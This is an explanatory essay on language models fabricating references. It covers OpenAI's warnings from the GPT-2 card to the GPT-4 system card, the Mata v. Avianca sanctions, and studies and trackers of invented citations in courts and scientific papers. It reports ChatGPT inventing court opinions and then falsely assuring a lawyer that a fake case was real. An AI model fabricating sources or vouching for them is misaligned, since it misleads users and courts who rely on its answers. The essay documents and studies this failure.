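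The WebGPT paper discusses the dangers of giving a model live access to the web. A model that could fill in forms might, for example, edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference for itself. But Nakano and colleagues rated this risk as very low for WebGPT, which could only send queries and follow links. They called for stricter proof of safety as models became more capable. They were writing a year before ChatGPT and about a different system, so the passage is not evidence of why ChatGPT had no search tool.

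### How the remedy has fared

Companies that sell legal research software later combined language models with their own collections of cases, and LexisNexis promised hallucination-free legal citations. Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. Each tool hallucinated in 17% to 33% of its answers, less often than GPT-4. The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it was incorrect or if it cited a source that did not support it. A tool that cited only real cases could still do badly, so these percentages are not rates of invented cases.

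Scientific references have a similar problem with details. Szeider (2026), in *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, gave agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 vague descriptions of 104 computer science papers, such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025", and asked for full references. Some agents had only web search. Others could search DBLP, a database of computer science publications, and either wrote the reference themselves or had software copy it directly from the database. These are the averages of three runs:

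| Result | Web search | Database, agent writes the reference | Database, software copies the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entirely correct | 28.2% | 47.1% | 82.7% |
| Missing details or authors | 16.4% | 36.5% | 0% |
| Wrong details | 6.7% | 0% | 0% |
| A different paper | 18.6% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Not found | 30.1% | 1.3% | 1.6% |

With web search, agents invented plausible details. One changed the author Ma'mon Abu Hammad to "Manal Abu Hammad", and agents made up page numbers when they could not find the real ones. With the database, agents that wrote the references themselves left out many details but got none wrong. Having software copy the database record fixed the omissions, but it could not help when the agent had picked the wrong paper. The test somewhat favors the database, DBLP, because Szeider also took the papers and the correct answers from it.

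Rao and Callison-Burch found that accuracy depends heavily on whether the search engine covers recent papers. GPT-5 got 59.7% of the details right for artificial intelligence papers from 2025 and 34.6% for those from 2026, although all were newer than its training data. The researchers then had the models revise their references against records that a separate program had fetched from bibliographic databases. The share of entirely correct references rose from about half to 78.3%. Revising in a separate step also worked better than letting the models search and write at once, which more often made correct details wrong.

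Software can also check references after a model has written them. *CITECHECK* (Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) searches several scholarly databases for the closest real publication and has a language model compare it with the reference. The program then labels the reference as exact, as a real work with wrong details, or as fabricated. It checks again when an identifier leads to a real paper with a different title, as happened when GPT-3 gave Basbøll an invented paper by Doris.

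Khajavi and colleagues designed CITECHECK to check whether a cited work exists and whether the reference describes it correctly. It labels a correct reference "exact" even if the paper does not support the claim. CITECHECK labeled 88.9% of test references correctly and did better than chatbots with web search. A language model had introduced the test errors into real physics references, so the program may do better or worse on errors that arise naturally.

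## What developers told users before the court cases

ChatGPT had no search tool at launch, so users had to look up a reference themselves to find out whether it was invented. Whether they had reason to check depended partly on what OpenAI had told them. OpenAI had warned about false output since 2019, first in a blunt warning to programmers. The notice on ChatGPT's homepage was much milder.

### The GPT-2 model card

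A model card is a short document in which developers state what a model is for, how they tested it and what its limits are. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-2 model card* (2019) that large language models like GPT-2 "do not distinguish fact from fiction", so it did not support any use that required the text to be true. This sentence was in the August 2019 version, and OpenAI kept it in November, when it released the largest GPT-2.

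The warning in OpenAI's GPT-2 model card covers references even without mentioning them, because a bibliography is useless unless it is true. Anyone who took the warning literally would not have used GPT-2 to write one. OpenAI also admitted in the card that it was hard to know how to test such a model thoroughly.

Few members of the public would have read the warning. OpenAI said in its release post that it had put the card on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to give people a sense of the problems inherent in language models. Xu and Mustafaraj (2024) note in *Tracing the Evolution of Information Transparency for OpenAI’s GPT Models* that the card named AI researchers and practitioners as the main intended users. Hugging Face, a site that distributes models, quoted the warning on its GPT-2 page, below the sample code for running the model. People who downloaded GPT-2 there could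 therefore see the warning, unlike people who only read text that someone else had generated with the model.

The release post also contains early evidence that GPT-2's text was persuasive. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate its credibility on a ten-point scale. The medium model, with 355 million parameters, scored 6.07, the next size up 6.72 and the largest 6.91. OpenAI discussed these scores together with propaganda, spam and the difficulty of detecting generated text. It was mainly concerned that people might use GPT-2 to deceive others, and it did not discuss users who might believe a false answer to their own question.

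### Rules for companies that built on GPT-3

OpenAI did not let the public download GPT-3. Developers sent text to the model over the internet and built its replies into their own products, so OpenAI could set conditions for developers. According to Xu and Mustafaraj, the GPT-3 model card of September 2020 extended the intended uses to commercial products and vaguely ruled out those that "cause societal harms". They also found that the main GPT-3 paper had a page and a half on the model's limitations, or 3.6% of its length.

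The more detailed restrictions were in separate usage rules. Tingiris (2021) explains in *Exploring GPT-3*, a handbook for developers, that OpenAI had to review and approve every application before it went live. OpenAI defined safety as freedom from conditions that can harm people, and listed misinformation among the harms, alongside death, injury and illness.

In a white paper on the European Union's planned AI law, OpenAI told lawmakers that it gave extra scrutiny to "high stakes applications" in fields such as law, medicine and finance. The company wrote the paper after mid-June 2022 and probably before it relaxed its reviews that October. According to an undated answer on its developer forum, *Is it allowed if I use the API*, developers could not use the model for an open-ended chatbot, partly because conversations might stray into medical or legal advice. Users of ChatGPT, which is an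 open-ended chatbot, could ask it for legal advice from the day it launched.

In September 2021, Lin and colleagues gave medical and legal advice as examples of uses that require high accuracy. They suggested that people might avoid using models in these areas without clear evidence that the models were reliably truthful.

The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) gives the date of each revision. The table lists the revisions up to February 2023 alongside the release of ChatGPT and the filing in *Mata*.

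| Date | Change or event |
|---|---|
| 26 February 2021 | OpenAI makes clear that it does not allow generators of tweets and Instagram posts |
| 12 March 2021 | It adds detailed requirements for individual uses |
| 4 August 2021 | It adds information about generating code |
| 15 November 2021 | It adds guidelines on content and revises the lists of approved and forbidden uses |
| 19 January 2022 | It simplifies the rules for copywriting and for writing articles |
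| 9 March 2022 | It reorganizes the rules as "App Review" |
| 7 June 2022 | It groups applications into categories, each with its own requirements |
| 25 October 2022 | Developers no longer have to wait for approval |
| 9 November 2022 | Developers no longer have to register their applications |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 15 February 2023 | OpenAI combines its rules and gives more specific guidance for high-risk industries |
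| 1 March 2023 | The lawyers in *Mata* file their brief |

Five weeks before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI stopped making developers wait for approval of their applications and relied on monitoring instead to catch those that broke the rules. OpenAI did not connect this change with ChatGPT in the changelog, and the review process had been for other companies' products, not its own.

Two weeks before the *Mata* filing, OpenAI published a version of its rules that explicitly dealt with law. *Usage policies* (2023), which applied to all users, prohibited the unauthorized practice of law and "offering tailored legal advice without a qualified person reviewing the information". It also required companies that offered legal products to consumers to tell them that AI was being used and that it had limitations.

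This rule would have done little to prevent what happened in *Mata*, because Schwartz was a lawyer and so counted as a qualified person. The rule also did not specify what the reviewer should check. A lawyer who assumes that the cases are real may check whether they support the argument but not whether they exist.

Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, told businesses that OpenAI restricted legal uses because its models were "not fine-tuned to provide legal advice". That phrase is not in a surviving copy of the February rules. It may come from one of two later versions that Xu and Mustafaraj found, dated 17 and 23 March 2023, which are missing from OpenAI's changelog. If so, it appeared too late to warn the lawyers who wrote the *Mata* brief. The phrase also suggests only that the model's legal advice may be poor, not that the model may invent court decisions to support it.

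The rules and white paper also dealt mainly with potential harm. Xu and Mustafaraj borrow a distinction between observed and anticipated harms from a taxonomy of language model risks by Weidinger and colleagues. They found that OpenAI's published assessments had become much more thorough over the years but remained mostly theoretical, with little evidence from products in use. OpenAI's treatment of legal advice fits this finding, since it had identified such advice as risky without describing a case in which an invented court decision misled someone.

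### ChatGPT's launch note and homepage

In its launch post for ChatGPT, OpenAI warned that the chatbot sometimes produced "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers", and gave three reasons why this was hard to fix. This was the first of five limitations the post listed, after a sample conversation and an explanation of how the model was trained. The post did not mention invented references or legal research.

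Other parts of the post could have reassured a reader. OpenAI wrote in the opening paragraph that ChatGPT could admit its mistakes and challenge incorrect premises. It illustrated this with a question about Christopher Columbus coming to the United States in 2015. InstructGPT, the earlier model, answered that Columbus had come and was very excited to be there. ChatGPT replied that Columbus died in 1506, then described what such a visit might have been like. A lawyer who had seen this example might reasonably have expected ChatGPT to object to a request for court decisions that did not exist.

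OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a "research preview" and asked users to report problems, particularly harmful output that could occur in ordinary use. It offered a chance to win up to $500 in credits for feedback. OpenAI was open about the product being unfinished, and it expected to learn about some of its faults from the users who encountered them.

People could use ChatGPT without reading the post, so the text in the product mattered more. The Verge's *OpenAI isn’t doing enough to make ChatGPT’s limitations clear*, from May 2023, quotes the homepage warning: "May occasionally generate incorrect information." *ChatGPT should include inline tips* (Willison, 2023) quotes another warning, which appeared on every page: "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". Both articles appeared about three months after the *Mata* filing, so they are weaker evidence of the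 wording Schwartz would have seen.

The wording of the second notice suggests that the model may make mistakes about real things, such as giving the wrong year for a court decision, but not that it may invent the decision itself.

"Occasionally" was also a poor description of how often ChatGPT invented references, even if it was fair for its answers as a whole. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 answers contain one reference each, and 55% of those references are fabricated, the rate Walters and Wilder found for GPT-3.5. Then 11 answers contain an invented reference, which is about 1% of all answers but more than half of the answers with references, the ones a researcher or lawyer would care about. A single notice for every kind of question can't convey both rates.

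### Altman's caution and the press

In December 2022, OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that ChatGPT was "incredibly limited" but "good enough at some things to create a misleading impression of greatness", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI founder warns against ChatGPT use for important matters*. He added that it was a mistake to use ChatGPT for important tasks, and that it was great for creative inspiration but not for reliable answers to factual questions.

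This advice clearly applied to legal research. Users didn't need special knowledge of language models to understand that a court filing is important and that whether a case exists is a factual question. But the advice appeared on Twitter and in the technology press, where many of ChatGPT's users would never have seen it. The Decoder's writer agreed that Altman was right, but suspected that modesty or clever management of expectations might have played a part in the advice.

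The article also listed faults that ChatGPT shared with other language models. They invented facts, stated them confidently and did not indicate how reliable their claims were or where they came from. Axios' *What ChatGPT can't do*, published on 24 January 2023, told a general audience that ChatGPT could not distinguish fact from fiction, which is nearly the wording of the GPT-2 card. It also reported one expert's estimate that ChatGPT made things up 15% to 20% of the time.

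Axios added that ChatGPT could not tell users where its information came from. Of these warnings, this came closest to describing the problem with references. It implied that a citation in ChatGPT's answer was not a record of where it had found something, but readers had to draw that conclusion themselves. Someone who asked ChatGPT for sources and received a list might instead have concluded that Axios was wrong.

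### The GPT-4 system card

A system card covers a whole product, including the model and the developer's usage rules and monitoring. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* appeared in March 2023, two weeks after the *Mata* filing. It was too late to help Schwartz but was the last major warning before the invented cases became a scandal. According to Xu and Mustafaraj, OpenAI devoted 17 pages to GPT-4's safety challenges, over a third of the documentation they examined for that model.

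OpenAI reported that GPT-4 hallucinated less than its latest GPT-3.5 model. In OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher at avoiding false claims about the world and 29 points higher at avoiding adding information to a text the user had supplied. References written from memory fall under the first type of test, but OpenAI did not report a separate result for them.

The card also explains why this progress might not make users safer. Hallucinations can become more dangerous as a model becomes more truthful, because users who find it reliable on subjects they know begin to trust it on others. Their trust makes them less likely to check. The number of false references that a user accepts depends on both the model and the user:

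false references accepted = references × share fabricated × share left unchecked

The table uses Walters and Wilder's fabrication rates for the two models. The shares left unchecked are made up, and the calculation assumes that users pick the references to check at random and that every check succeeds.

| Model and user | Fabricated, of 100 references | Left unchecked | False references accepted |
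|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, wary user | 55 | 20% | 11 |
| GPT-4, equally wary user | 18 | 20% | 3.6 |
| GPT-4, trusting user | 18 | 80% | 14.4 |

At these rates, users of the better model would accept more errors only if they left more than about three times as many references unchecked. OpenAI did not claim to have measured such a change in behavior. Its argument shows that a lower error rate does not guarantee fewer accepted errors, but not that GPT-4 had made matters worse.

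GPT-4's mistakes were also often more convincing than those of earlier models. OpenAI attributed this partly to its authoritative tone and partly to the accurate details around the false ones, an effect Hickman had already noticed in ChatGPT's references. OpenAI also wrote that GPT-4 still made up facts and could "double-down on incorrect information", as GPT-3 had done when it attributed the unavailability of a nonexistent article to a paywall.

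The GPT-4 system card's sections on hallucination and excessive trust contain no example of an invented reference or court case, although the people OpenAI recruited to test the model included legal experts. The section on economic effects gives legal services as an example of work that had long required years of training but that GPT-4 might still change. That passage does not explain how GPT-4 might mislead a lawyer who used it.

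OpenAI recommended that companies using its models give their customers detailed documentation and remind them to evaluate the output critically. OpenAI provided ChatGPT to users directly, and it reminded them through the short notices on the screen.

### Whether the warnings were enough

In OpenAI's defense, it had told users plainly, before anyone filed the *Mata* brief, that ChatGPT could give false answers that looked right. Its co-founder had said publicly that nobody should use it for important work. A careful person could conclude from these warnings that the output needed checking, without a list of every possible type of false answer. The Verge accepted part of this argument in its article and assigned some of the blame to users who ignored the warnings.

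The counterargument is that a general notice does not prepare a user for a false answer that looks like evidence. People normally use references to check claims, so a user who has read that ChatGPT may be wrong might ask it for sources as a precaution. If it then supplies a case with a volume, page, court and year, the user may feel that the precaution has worked. The word "nonsensical" in the launch post may have made this worse, because *Varghese* did not look like nonsense at first sight. Fortune (2023) reported that Schwartz later told the court, "I did not comprehend that ChatGPT could fabricate cases".

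OpenAI's warnings gave users, especially professionals, good reason to check ChatGPT's answers before relying on them. But the warnings did not mention that ChatGPT might give a complete reference to a source that did not exist. Meta's warning on the Galactica demo that the model might hallucinate did not mention references specifically either.

OpenAI could have been more specific by adding a sentence about invented papers and court cases, which would have required no new research. Basbøll had published five references from GPT-3 in July 2022, along with the results of checking them, and msravi's list of nonexistent works was on Hacker News within days of ChatGPT's release.

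General disclaimers benefit the company because they cover errors nobody has thought of yet. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) describes OpenAI's later rules on legal advice as part of the company's effort to protect itself from liability, and notes that ChatGPT still gave legal advice, including draft contracts, to anyone who asked. This shows that a rule about legal advice can limit a company's responsibility without changing what the chatbot produces, though it is not evidence of OpenAI's motives in 2022.

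The Verge and Willison both wanted OpenAI to do more. Willison called the notice on every page "clearly inadequate" and argued for tips within the conversation. Such a tip could appear when a user asks for papers or court decisions, warning that some may not exist and that the user should look up each one. It would reach the people at risk when they needed it, and it would not have to describe how reliable every other kind of answer is.

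Even a well-placed tip might lose its effect with repetition. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-4 system card that users might pay less attention over time when the model hedged or refused. Some of its early studies also suggested that cautious language increased excessive trust, because users came to believe the model would flag uncertain answers. Those findings concern caution in the model's own answers, and a fixed notice from the developer may work differently. A tip that appeared only with references would at least be rarer than a warning on every page, and users could act on it immediately by searching for the title or case name.

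## What the court cases showed that earlier records had not

The court file in *Mata v. Avianca* is valuable because it records what the lawyers did as well as what ChatGPT produced. It contains the prompts written by Steven Schwartz, the lawyer who used ChatGPT, along with ChatGPT's answers, the invented opinions and the lawyers' sworn explanations. Searching for the case name would have exposed *Varghese*, one of the invented opinions. Schwartz testified that he did search for it and could not find it.

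### From the filing in March to the sanctions in June

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, claiming that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023, Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case because Mata had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Schwartz, wanted to argue that a bankruptcy had paused the deadline. Castel (2023) explains in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* that Schwartz's firm had a research service with limited access to federal cases, so he tried ChatGPT, which he had not used before.

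Schwartz first told ChatGPT to argue that the defendant's bankruptcy suspends the deadline. It gave a general answer in his favor without citing any cases. He then asked for supporting case law, specific holdings and more cases, and ChatGPT made them up. Each request assumed that courts had ruled the way Schwartz hoped. Avianca's lawyers later wrote that the brief cited no existing authority for the argument.

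The firm filed the brief on 1 March. Schwartz was not admitted to practice in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed it under penalty of perjury. LoDuca had checked the style but had not read any of the cases. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the decisions and that the few they had found did not support the argument. The court could not find several of the cited decisions either, and in April it ordered LoDuca to produce copies of nine.

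On 25 April, LoDuca filed an affidavit that Schwartz had written, with the text of all but one of the decisions. ChatGPT had generated six of these texts. The affidavit said that the texts might be incomplete because they came from an unnamed "online database". The lawyers said they could not find the remaining decision, *Zicherman*, which LoDuca described as a case that the court had cited in *Varghese*. The *Varghese* opinion did not exist.

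The invented texts resemble court opinions only at first glance. *Varghese* names three real judges as its panel, but one belongs to a different appeals court. It starts as a claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese and turns into a claim by Anish Varghese, who could not board an overbooked flight. It ends without a conclusion. *Petersen v. Iran Air*, another of the six, confuses Washington, D.C., with the state of Washington and cites itself as a precedent. Castel called the legal analysis in *Varghese* "gibberish" and thought its opening passages alone should have alerted LoDuca.

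On 4 May, Castel ordered LoDuca to explain why the court should not sanction him, and called the circumstances unprecedented. Schwartz (2023) responded on 25 May with *Affidavit*, the first admission that the cases came from ChatGPT. Willison, in *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused*, quotes Schwartz's statement that he "did locate and cite" the cases in consultation with ChatGPT. The word "locate" implies that the cases already existed. In a later declaration, Schwartz wrote that the May order had made him suspect a major flaw in "the search aspects" of the program, although ChatGPT had no search features at the time.

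Schwartz also submitted undated screenshots in which he asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case and whether the others were fake. ChatGPT answered that the cases were real and that he could find them in the usual legal databases. In May, Schwartz presented the screenshots as evidence that ChatGPT had assured him its content was reliable, which suggested that he had asked before filing. In June, he wrote that he had asked only after the order of 4 May, when he already suspected the answer. The screenshots are good evidence that ChatGPT described an invented case as real, but not that this answer misled anyone.

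On 22 June, Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly and ordered them to send letters to Mata and to every judge named as the author of an invented opinion. He wrote that there was nothing inherently improper about using a reliable AI tool, and that the record would have looked quite different if the lawyers had admitted the problem in March or April. He based his finding of bad faith largely on what they did after others had questioned the cases.

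At least one court dealt with fictitious authorities before the *Mata* opinion. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database of court decisions, lists an appeal in Western Australia, brought by someone without a lawyer, that failed on 8 May 2023. The judges found that the authorities the appellant cited did not exist, and they suspected that ChatGPT had helped write some of the submissions. *Mata* is much better evidence that language models fabricate references because the prompts and answers survive and the lawyers admitted which program they had used.

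### Five features of the case compared with the earlier record

The table compares *Mata* with evidence from before 2023. "Not found" is less conclusive than "observed" or "measured", because someone may have seen the same thing without publishing it, or published it where few people looked.

| Feature | In *Mata* | Closest evidence from before 2023 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citations | Six nonexistent decisions with full references | Meta's count of invented titles from a version of Galactica | Measured before, for papers |
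| Real names attached to them | Real judges as authors of the opinions | Galactica and ChatGPT credited real scientists with nonexistent papers | Observed before |
| Opinions written to support the citations | Excerpts from all six decisions | GPT-3 quoted from an invented paper about sleep | Not found before |
| False confirmation | ChatGPT answered that *Varghese* exists | None, though users reported similar answers in January 2023 | Not found before |
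| A professional's failure to check | Two lawyers relied on the cases in court | Enthusiasm for GPT-3's references, with no sign that anyone had checked them | Not found before in work with legal consequences |

Before 2023, fabrication had been measured only for scientific references. Meta's researchers counted invented titles for machine learning methods and datasets, but nobody had published a similar count for court cases. The published examples from that period involved papers, books, news interviews and web addresses, but no court decisions.

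A judge named on a fabricated opinion appears to have exercised the authority of a court, which is why Castel listed harm to the reputation of judges and courts among the consequences. A scientist named on a fabricated paper instead gets credit for work that does not exist. ChatGPT did the same thing in both cases, putting a likely name where the format required one.

The most interesting new evidence is the text of the invented opinions. None was complete. Schwartz testified that ChatGPT had produced summaries or excerpts, and *Miller v. United Airlines* had only two introductory paragraphs. The lawyers nevertheless submitted these texts when a court demanded the originals. *Varghese* contains references to four other nonexistent cases, as well as the corrupted and misused references described earlier. GPT-3 had done something similar on a small scale when it quoted a few words from the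 invented paper by "Rosalind Doris" and then supplied a reference for it, but no one seems to have asked it for the paper itself.

GPT-3 already had the abilities needed to write the full text of a made-up source. In 2022 Thunström had it write a whole academic paper about itself, and it could presumably have written one under somebody else's name. Asking a library for the full text is a sensible way to check a reference, but *Mata* showed in practice that a language model can meet the same request by generating more text.

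Whether false confirmation counts as already known depends on the cutoff date. Natan Slifkin reported in January 2023 that ChatGPT had denied making up papers that turned out not to exist. His report came several weeks before the *Mata* brief, but too late to count as knowledge from 2022. Kadavath and colleagues had found a related weakness in July 2022, but only on trivia and similar tasks.

The lawyers' failure to check is evidence about people rather than the model. The nearest precedent is Thunström's experiment, in which readers praised the references GPT-3 supplied. But nothing in that experiment depended on accuracy, whereas LoDuca signed a statement that the brief's contents were true.

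### The argument that the cases revealed nothing new about the flaw

Someone who knew the earlier record could argue that the court cases were news only to the public. The argument has four premises:

1. People had documented before 2023 that language models invent things.
2. Some of these documents dealt with references.
3. Legal references do not differ in kind from scientific ones.
4. ChatGPT did nothing in the court cases that nobody had documented.

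If all four are true, the cases taught people about lawyers, courts and the cost of errors, but nothing about language models.

Invention was already documented before the court cases, and OpenAI itself had warned of it. The records were scattered over blog posts, a discussion site, research on summaries and an appendix about a model that had been online for two days, and none of them gave an error rate for ChatGPT. A critic could object that they therefore did not amount to knowledge, but that does not show that the cases revealed anything new. *Mata* gives no error rate either, since it concerns a single conversation that became public because it went badly. The scattered record mainly explains why lawyers had not heard of the flaw even though it had already been described.

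The earlier records gave only limited evidence of how often language models invented references. The main survey of hallucination did not mention the problem. Meta's count came from a test in which the model had to name a paper every time, so it could not show what happens when a user asks an ordinary question. Basbøll and msravi did ask ordinary questions, but each checked only five references. Still, the five that msravi got from ChatGPT are enough to show that the flaw existed, because they came from the same product that Schwartz used three months later and anybody could repeat the test in a few minutes.

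In 2022, there were good reasons to expect a model to do better with legal references than with scientific ones. American court opinions are in the public domain, so developers could train models on their full text, and courts often cite earlier decisions. Legal references also have a stricter format than references to scientific papers. Until somebody tested it, the idea that a model would invent cases as readily as papers was a prediction. Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) note in *Large Legal Fictions* that earlier research on hallucination in law had covered only tasks with a supplied text, such as summarizing an opinion.

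The explanation for why models fabricate references to papers also predicted that they would fabricate court cases. Most decisions are as obscure as most papers, and a strict citation format helps a model imitate a reference but not remember one. Later measurements support this, since models make fewer errors about famous cases than about ordinary ones, as they do with papers. A careful reader in 2022 could have been fairly confident, though not certain, that models would invent cases, and *Mata* confirmed that they did.

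The claim that ChatGPT did nothing undocumented is the weakest of the four. Taken literally, it is false if the table above is right, because no one seems to have published an example from before 2023 of a model producing the text of a work it had invented, or insisting when asked that the work was real. A defender can answer that neither is a new kind of behavior, because a model that continues its own text tends to stay consistent with what it invented earlier. GPT-3 did this when it named Rosalind Doris as the author of the essay it had written for Basbøll. On this view, ChatGPT did the same when it agreed that *Varghese* exists.

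This answer is right that the cases revealed no new cause and no new basic type of error, but it doesn't cover what happens when someone tries to check a reference. People who knew only that ChatGPT invents references might reasonably have thought they could protect themselves by asking it for the full text, or by asking whether the case was real. The *Mata* file shows both precautions failing, one after the other.

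### What researchers measured only afterwards

Dahl and colleagues say their study provides the first systematic evidence on legal hallucinations in publicly available models. They drew 5,000 decisions at random from each of the three levels of the American federal courts and asked each of four models more than 200,000 questions about them. The 14 types of question ranged from simple, such as which court decided the case, to difficult, such as what its central holding was.

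On questions whose answers the researchers could check against legal databases, GPT-4 was wrong 58% of the time and Llama 2 88%. The few refusals did not count as errors. The models gave their most likely answers, so the errors did not come from random word choice. For questions without a recorded answer, the researchers asked twice and counted a hallucination if the two answers contradicted each other. This method misses any error that a model repeats, so the measured rate is a minimum. For questions about a case's central holding, that minimum was 63%.

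The errors were not spread evenly:

| Comparison | Fewest errors | Most errors |
|---|---|---|
| Level of court | Supreme Court | District courts |
| Regional appeals courts | Courts covering California, New York, Pennsylvania and New England | The D.C. Circuit, and generally those in the middle of the country |
| Prominence, among Supreme Court cases | Roughly the most prominent tenth | Less prominent cases |
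| Date, among Supreme Court cases | 1953 to 1969 | The oldest and the newest |

Prominence here is a score based on how often other decisions cite a case and how prominent those decisions are. Errors became much rarer above the 90th percentile for every model except Llama 2, one of the four tested. Meta had found the same pattern for papers, where the most-cited works were the least prone to error. But the models did worst on the D.C. Circuit, which lawyers generally regard as the most influential appeals court, so a court's reputation alone does not explain how easily models recall its decisions.

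Dahl and colleagues also asked questions with false premises. They asked for details of a judge's dissent in a case in which that judge had not dissented, and for the year in which the Supreme Court overruled a decision that it had never overruled. Most models often answered as if the premise were true. Llama 2 hardly ever did, but this did not show that it knew the cases, because it often replied that a real case or judge did not exist.

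Schwartz's prompts had a similar weakness, because they assumed that courts had accepted his argument. Nearly every question in the study named a real decision, so its error rates measure how poorly the models knew the law and cannot show how often a request like his produces invented cases. The task closest to his request was naming a case that a given opinion cites, which was in the group where errors rose sharply.

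The models did best on the study's simplest question, whether a given case exists, partly because they tended to answer yes about any case. The researchers confirmed this by asking about fake ones. ChatGPT's assurance that *Varghese* was real therefore looks like part of a general tendency rather than an accident of one conversation.

The study also measured calibration. The researchers sorted answers into ten groups by the model's confidence and compared the confidence in each group with the share of correct answers. In its usual form, the calculation is

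calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |average confidence − share correct|

GPT-4's overall calibration error was 0.19, the same as for a model that is 90% confident in every answer but right 71% of the time. GPT-3.5 scored 0.099, Google's PaLM 2 scored 0.057 and Llama 2 scored 0.421. All four were overconfident. GPT-4 was right more often than GPT-3.5, but its confidence was a worse guide to when it was right, so its wrong answers were more likely to mislead a user who relied on that confidence.

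### False references in court since 2023

Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, started his database in April 2025 to find out whether hallucinations were a problem for the courts. The database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI, along with some in which judges may have used AI. Most of these involve false references, but Charlotin also includes false quotations and misrepresented decisions. The entry for *Mata* lists ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases.

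| Date of the count | Decisions in the database |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | 116 |
| December 2025 | 712 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 |

The first figure comes from Willison (2025), and the second from Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), which adds that courts wrote about 90% of the 712 decisions in 2025. The latest figure comes from Robert (2026), *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. The database has grown twentyfold in 18 months, partly because searching has improved and people have sent in cases.

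The number of cases appears to have fallen during 2026. Robert reports 462 for the first quarter, 435 for the second, 376 for the third, and 117 for the fourth by late November. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better models and tools. It may be too early to be sure, because some decisions come to light late. The four figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 decisions from before 2026, but the database contained only 712 at the end of December 2025. More than 200 older decisions were apparently found after that, and the same could happen with decisions from autumn 2026.

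The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate list of British cases. *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (Lee, 2026) gives the total for early September, and *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) gives the total for 28 October. The list includes suspected and disputed incidents as well as confirmed ones. People without a lawyer account for 64% of the entries and lawyers or their teams for 18%, and the rest are mixed or unclear. In February 2025, Lee knew of two or three British cases and expected better technology to solve the problem.

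Three matters from 2026 show how varied the incidents have become.

In *SRA v Kumar*, decided on 25 August, the tribunal that disciplines solicitors in England and Wales removed a foreign lawyer from the register after his submissions and correspondence were found to contain nonexistent cases. According to Lee, the lawyer admitted using AI and had used it again after the first errors were found. Nobody accused him of dishonesty. The tribunal also considered a criminal conviction, but said it would have removed him for the use of AI alone.

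Two judges at the High Court in London found a senior prosecutor's explanation for citing a non-existent case "unsatisfactory", according to a Guardian report of 3 November quoted in the blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026). The newspaper understood that the reference came from an AI answer that had appeared during an internet search.

A federal court in Nevada criticized lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, over invented citations. *AI Hallucinations*, a page of reports on the technology site Techdirt, reported in June that the brief they filed as a correction contained more fake cases.

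None of this shows how often legal work contains invented cases. The lists leave out false references that nobody noticed, and they do not record how many filings people prepared with AI. Charlotin himself thinks there are not that many cases, "all things considered". That seems a reasonable view of the total burden on the courts, but opponents still have to look for decisions that do not exist.

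Invented cases can also remain in legal records after a lawsuit ends. Castel attached the text of *Varghese* to the opinion, so it is now part of a genuine court document. The lawyers defending Schwartz and the firm accidentally listed three of the fake cases as authorities in the first version of their brief, then corrected it. A British tribunal judge quoted by Lee refused to name suspected inventions because a language model might learn them from the published decision and cite them again.

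### False references in scientific papers

Of the false references counted so far, far more are in scientific papers than in court filings. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four large collections. They searched for each cited title in two scholarly indexes, used a language model to remove non-academic items and clean up garbled titles, then searched Google Scholar for the remaining titles.

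Some titles had always been impossible to find because of misprints, obscure sources or software errors. The researchers therefore did not treat every missing title as an invention. They took the rate from the years before ChatGPT as normal and counted only the excess:

invented references = titles not found − titles one would normally fail to find

The normal rate was stable until late 2022. By August 2025, the excess had reached these levels:

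| Collection | Share of references | Estimated number in August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv (preprints in physics, mathematics and computer science) | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (preprints in biology) | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (working papers in social science and law) | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (published biomedical papers) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Assuming the trend continued to the end of the year, Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 invented references in 2025 in these collections alone. The number is less exact than it looks, because it is a projection and almost two thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where the researchers examined a random tenth of the papers. The method also can't identify which individual references are false. The true number of bad references is probably higher, because the method doesn't count real titles with wrong details and most of the scientific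 literature lies outside the four collections.

The increase in missing titles could have causes other than AI, but the researchers found that it was larger in fields, and in individual papers, whose wording showed more signs of AI use. It was also spread over many papers with a few invented references each. Papers whose references were mostly untraceable were rare and had increased much less. This is what one would expect if authors took references from a chatbot and checked some of them.

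Rates of 0.2% to 2% are far below those found in experiments, such as Walters and Wilder's 18% for GPT-4. The figures are compatible because authors still find most of their references without language models and remove some of the false ones. Nobody can therefore estimate the damage to the literature from a model's error rate alone.

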